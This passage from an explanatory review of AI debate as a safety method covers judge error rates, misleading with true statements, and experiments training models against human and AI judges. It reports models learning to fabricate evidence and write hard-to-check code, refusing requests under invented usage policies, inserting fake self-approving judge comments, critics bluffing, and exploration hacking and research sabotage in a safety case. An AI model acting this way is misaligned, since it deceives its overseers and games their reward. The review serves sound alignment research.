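Bob can't list every possible question, so Irving suggested saving a copy of him once the topic of the debate is known. During the debate, the copy indicates whether to overrule people on each question that comes up. Testing it on a sample of other questions shows whether it overrules people too often. One difficulty is that the copy may need to have worked out much of its strategy in advance. Also, with ordinary limits on computing power, the guarantee covers only sets of errors that a debater can describe efficiently.

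The limit also depends on which questions one counts. Suppose people are wrong on 10,000 out of a million everyday questions, or 1%. If the debaters learn to end every debate on one of those 10,000, people will be wrong every time. An overseer could instead measure ε on the questions that trained debaters ask, which are visible in their debates, but would still be assuming that people are mostly right about those.

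The computer scientist Wei Dai asked how anyone could check ε by experiment, since many of the questions have no known answers to compare with people's. Irving replied that on some questions, a larger team with more expertise and time could produce more accurate answers, and comparing these with the usual answers would give some idea of the error rate. He added that developers could also increase ε until the debates stopped making useful progress and then reduce it a little. He admitted that this option was not very good, but expected that developers would have to use it for some safety settings.

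These replies only partly answer Dai's objection. Comparing ordinary judges with experts reveals the mistakes that experts avoid, but not the biases that both groups share. Increasing ε until debate stops being useful shows how much error debate can tolerate, but people may make more error than that.

Another problem from the same discussion is that the judgements that matter to one question may cover only a tiny fraction of all possible questions. So if Bob chooses his set after hearing the question, he may be able to overrule all of them.

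Zhang and colleagues face a similar difficulty in their mathematical model of a person questioning a single AI. They prove that a person who sometimes makes mistakes can keep the risk of accepting a false claim below a chosen level, provided there are limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. Anyone applying the result has to supply both limits. For instance, if a conference schedule has 50 requirements and contains a conflict, someone who checks one requirement at random has at least a 1 in 50 chance of picking one that exposes it. But how often that person will misread the schedule can't be worked out from the schedule.

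Better research on people could help supply such figures. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, argues that researchers have paid remarkably little attention to the human judgements used to train and supervise AI systems. It lists biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

### Misleading with true statements

A debater can take advantage of a judge without saying anything false, most simply by leaving things out. Khan and colleagues observe that when a consultant presents no contrary evidence, the judge can't easily tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

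In a debate, an opponent can supply the missing fact if they know it and have time to present it. Irving and colleagues proposed telling the judge to punish a debater whom the opponent exposes as misleading, even if the result doesn't answer the original question. This is meant to teach debaters not to mislead, but until they learn, some debates may end without a useful answer.

The choice of words can mislead too. If a drug reduces the risk of a stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, it halves the risk and prevents one stroke per 1,000 patients. Both descriptions are true, but a judge who hears only the first may think the benefit is large. An opponent can correct this by giving the second.

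Framing is harder to correct when the question is unclear. The other 12 mistaken verdicts that Kenton and colleagues studied came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In eight of them, the judge misunderstood the question. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater read them in a way that supported the false answer. In the other two cases, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. The sample is small, with only 12 debates and a single AI judge.

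Clearer questions would help in experiments, but people often ask for advice before they know exactly what they want. Michael and colleagues considered letting debaters gather information from the judge before settling on an answer. They warned that debaters might persuade the judge to accept a framing that leads to an answer against the judge's interests. For example, someone deciding whether to take a job might agree early on to treat it as a question about salary, and get a well-supported answer that overlooks what matters more to them.

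The order of true statements can also matter. Suppose a judge starts at even odds and there are eight facts, four on each side, each of which doubles or halves the odds of an answer. A judge who hears all eight ends up back at even odds. But a judge who stops as soon as the odds reach 10 to 1 will reach a confident verdict at 16 to 1 if the four favourable facts come first. If the facts alternate, the judge never gets past 2 to 1.

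Experimenters can control some effects of order. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write their arguments at the same time, because their earlier work suggested that taking turns could favour the second speaker. They also produced a second version of every debate with the order of the arguments swapped. This swap does not, however, change the order of the points within each argument.

Holland and colleagues point out that a judge can reach the correct verdict and still be misled about other things during the debate. A judge might rightly conclude that a bridge is safe but form a low opinion of a rival builder, because the winning debater took every example of an unsafe bridge from that builder's work. If the other debater is rewarded only for winning the verdict, it has no reason to correct that impression.

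## What training against a judge rewards

Most of the debaters and consultants described so far were not trained on the judge's verdicts. Such training makes whatever arguments the judge approves more common, including false ones if the judge sometimes approves them.

### How approval comes to reward errors

A judge can approve an answer because it is right or because the judge misses a mistake in it. When the model can't solve the question, the judge can approve its answer only by missing the mistake.

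Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right, and the judge approves 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Some answers happen to include an invented statistic, which raises the approval rate for wrong answers to 60% and doesn't affect right ones. Training then makes invented statistics more common, even if nobody asked the model to deceive anyone and it has no plan to. Once every answer includes one, overall approval has risen from 66% to 78%, which looks like progress, but the model still gets only 60% of questions right. The chance that an approved answer is right has fallen from 82% to 69%.

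### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two small models. One read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote computer programs.

For the reading task, the reward came from a model that predicts human approval. The researchers tried two such models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study usually checked programs with two or three simple tests.

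People then evaluated answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. The 10 programming evaluators, all students, had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
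|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise there comes from its wrong answers becoming more convincing.

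The reading model made up evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, its fabricated evidence was more persuasive. It supported one answer about open-access journals with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The programming model began to write tangled programs that were hard to check by reading. In one example, its program passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to see.

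Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. A similar detector had spotted flawed programs from a deliberately deceptive model almost perfectly, but theirs did little better than guessing on the newly trained model. This casts doubt on the idea that debaters could discover each other's lies by reading activations, because a model that has only picked up misleading habits may have no intention to deceive for a detector to find.

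Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that major bugs may explain much of this result. The training code cut the passages so short that about 87% no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the model that gave the reward never saw the passage. The model being trained therefore had little chance to raise its reward by being right, which left persuasion as the main way to do so.

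When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, accuracy rose above 70%. They no longer found reward hacking, in which the reward rises without the improvement it is meant to measure. They reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real evaluators have no time to check long documents.

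The criticism seems largely right about the reading task. Those results show what a model learns from being rewarded for approval when it cannot find the right answer, which is not typical of training. Debate is meant for systems that know more than their judge and so can at least give the right answer.

### An invented policy that fooled stronger judges

AI judges have similar weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes training small models on requests whose answers can't simply be marked right or wrong. The researchers taught judge models to imitate a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, and used the judges' scores as the reward. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, the reward kept rising but gpt-oss-120b's own scores eventually fell. When the judges reasoned first, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose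 too, so the training appeared to work.

The trained models had learned to refuse requests by claiming that they broke a usage policy, which the models invented to fit each request. They then added an assessment saying that the refusal was appropriate. A model with only 8 billion parameters learned to do this well enough to fool gpt-oss-120b. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which chose its entries in a creative writing test over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The models learned to fabricate this explanation during training, although no one had asked them to.

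### Mathematics with and without a critic

In mathematics, researchers can compare the judge's approval with the true answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. The researchers trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Training did not change the judge, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

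They compared three kinds of training.

- **Judge only.** Alice writes a solution, and the judge votes eight times on whether her final answer is right. Her reward is the share of votes in her favour.
- **Judge and critic.** Bob, who is the same model in a different role, criticises Alice's solution before the judge votes. He receives the share of votes that Alice loses.
- **True answers.** Alice earns a reward for matching the correct answer. This gives a rough upper limit for the other two.

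| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward kept rising |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy held |

Adding the critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on true answers. Kenton and colleagues think the steady accuracy after the peak matters more than the two extra points. Without true answers to compare with, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

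The judge also stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. Kenton and colleagues measured reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge who is always right and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Without the critic, the coefficient declined steadily.

Alice was winning without Bob by writing comments in her solutions that approved her own work, in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

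One problem asks about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. A colleague knows only that letter 8 of 9 has been typed by lunchtime, and must work out how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, which gives 128 orders. The right answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch or might receive it later in the afternoon. The real judge accepted Alice's solution, which included a made-up Bob who could find no flaws and a made-up judge who found the logic clean.

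When a real Bob took part, Alice did not develop these habits, although she still took shortcuts. In one debate, she found the minimum of an expression using a value that the variables could never reach. Bob pointed this out in under 100 words, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed. Irving and colleagues hoped debate would work this way. In another debate, Bob invented an objection to a correct solution, and the judge checked it and rejected it.

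The two-point difference at the peak is less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues report a 99.87% probability that the critic helped, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. The runs with a critic also used a quarter of the learning rate, and about half of each batch trained Bob, so slower training could have delayed the hacking. That is probably not the whole explanation, since Alice's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through and then held steady.

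Another result helps explain why judge hacking is so easy to learn. When Alice's reward was based on true answers, it was much higher on the problems she had trained on than on new ones, but the gap was much smaller with an AI judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems. If so, a trick that works on the judge once can work on almost any question, and Alice can reuse it for many false answers.

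### Why the critic needed a word limit

Bob can hack the judge too. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe early experiments without a word limit in their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper. Bob's critiques grew long, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer arguments. Alice's accuracy then collapsed.

Alice learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong solutions. If the judge approves 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, the difference is 50 percentage points. If Bob persuades the judge to approve only 2% of the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones, the difference is one point, which chance variation in the votes can easily hide.

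Kenton and colleagues limited the critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and penalised Bob for exceeding the limit, though he could still reason privately at any length. The limit mostly stopped him from dominating, but at 150 words he was already using bold text and emphatic language, and he occasionally dominated. It also left him less room to explain a subtle error, so the judge may miss flaws that a longer critique would have made clear.

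Bob's instructions made little difference. The default prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this, comparing Bob to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. After training, developers would keep only Alice's first answer, so it doesn't matter if Bob lies as long as her answers are right.

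This gives up part of the original hope for debate, which was that both debaters would tell the truth. For it to work, Bob's real objections to wrong solutions must still persuade the judge more often than his invented objections to right ones.

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. Bob then relied mainly on bluffing. He made up quotations from Alice's solution or claimed that she had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed, although it could have checked the solution. When Alice was allowed to reply to the critique, her accuracy rose almost to its level with the normal judge and no reply. Allowing a reply made no difference with the normal judge.

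In a separate test, Bob earned rewards for telling the truth and learned fairly well to say whether a solution was right. When the reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, Bob improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge is hard to sway or its votes are too noisy to learn from.

More encouragingly for honesty, training overrode instructions to give convincing wrong answers, and Alice's accuracy peaked at about the same level as it did with normal instructions. Kenton and colleagues think that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending an error. This happened with and without a critic, so debate doesn't explain it. An instruction in a prompt is also much easier to override than a goal the model has already learned.

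### Why other training experiments gave different results

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of a similar experiment by Wells and others, also from 2026. In that experiment, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model solved and criticised mathematics problems for a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the judge became less reliable. The critic learned to attack correct solutions in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more of them. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution in the first and attack it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply.

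The solver presumably kept improving because right solutions still did somewhat better than wrong ones, even when the judge rejected most of both. Developers who want only the solver's answers might find this acceptable, but it would be a poor basis for trusting the judge's verdicts.

The judge may have held up better at Google DeepMind for several reasons. Kenton and colleagues emphasise that the Qwen model had largely mastered its problems before training, so the researchers restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. A critic facing a solver who is nearly always right has few real errors to point out, and can win more often only by inventing some. The Qwen critic could also write several hundred words per turn. Its judge may also have been too weak, since Bob bluffed in much the same way when Kenton and colleagues weakened theirs. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time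 in a single experiment.

Gould and others at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a cheaper substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge scored the results. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if a debater always used the best-scoring of ten attempts, for example. The method took about 52,500 model calls per question, so the main tests covered only 28 questions.

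On coding problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this effect. Letting the solver reply helped further on coding problems and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. Choosing the most effective critiques made no detectable difference, so a critic that simply followed instructions worked about as well as one optimised to win.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after preliminary runs in which a frozen critic did no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible. Picking the best of ten solutions to one question gives the solver little chance to exploit a particular critic, whereas long training lets it learn what that critic misses and exploit it on every question. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks that spread across questions, and that optimising the critic may help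 only once the solver begins to exploit a fixed one.

An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), tested whether training debaters to win makes the judge more accurate. It trained a small Llama model to argue about stories hidden from the judge. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved, but training consultants produced no clear gain in accuracy. The debaters learned to quote 96% more of the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves.

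An AI judge not used in training largely agreed with the training judge about which debaters were more persuasive (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned tricks that worked on the training judge in particular. But judging was just as accurate when debaters could not reply to each other, so the gains in accuracy probably came from the extra quotations, which the software verified, rather than from refutation.

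### Why mathematics is a favourable case

A judge can check most of a mathematical argument by reading it. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to reject any solution that relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, partly because Alice might cite theorems that don't exist. This rule is sensible for competition problems, but in medicine or history it would exclude most of the evidence, because nobody can prove within an argument that a clinical trial took place.

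The judge in the main experiment could also solve most of the problems alone. Debate is meant for questions the judge can't solve alone, and the bluffing seen with the weakened judge may happen on those questions too.

Mathematics was harder to judge than necessary because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right. Flawed reasoning can still lead to a right answer, so even after Bob found a real flaw, the judge might have to solve the problem. Judging the reasoning itself could be easier.

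For tasks without clear answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring progress with a more powerful AI judge that takes no part in training. That judge could still be misled by fabrications. When Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b in much the same role, it gave high scores to refusals based on invented policies.

### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. One copy of the system advises the staff. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset.

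The argument has four claims.

1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind. Their aim is to identify the missing evidence.

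A system can play close to its best even if truth has no advantage, since a debater can become excellent at a game that rewards lying. The main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. One proposed test is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back.

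Kenton and colleagues ran a simpler check by matching each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Neither seemed to improve much after about 40% of training. That suggests their play had stabilized, but the check can't detect a strategy that neither debater has tried.

The truth advantage matters most for the claim that good play means few wrong answers. If a fabricated explanation can survive the best available criticism, a system can play perfectly and still lie. Buhl and colleagues rely on debate rules that deal with obfuscated arguments and on human judgements that reliably reward correct answers to the questions that debates end on. They had prover-estimator debate in mind, but Guan and Hou got poor early results when they trained models with it.

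Convincing evidence would require long training runs in which the debaters can invent facts and researchers who know the answers measure how often false ones still win. The Google DeepMind experiment is the closest so far, and its best model with a critic got about a quarter of new problems wrong. Most of those errors probably reflect limited ability, because training on true answers left almost as many errors.

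Keeping errors rare during use also depends on the truth advantage, because continued training rewards the system through the same debates. If the judge has a blind spot on a new topic, this training will teach the system to exploit it. Developers would need to show that the judge remains reliable on the questions people actually ask, perhaps by having larger expert teams recheck a random sample of verdicts.

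The claim about harm depends mainly on the setting. Buhl and colleagues require that ρk be small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the most damage a single decision can do and k is the number of decisions before the next round of training. If one bad decision could waste at most a day's work and the system makes 50 decisions between rounds, it could waste at most 50 days' work before training can correct it. Evidence for this claim would include tests of whether the data centre is isolated and estimates of the most damage a single output could do.

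The research papers seem to be the weak point. Most false results would only waste time, but one that led a company to believe its next model was safe could do far more damage than ρ allows for. An error rate of 1% would allow 100 false papers in 10,000, and a system acting to cause harm would choose which ones to falsify.
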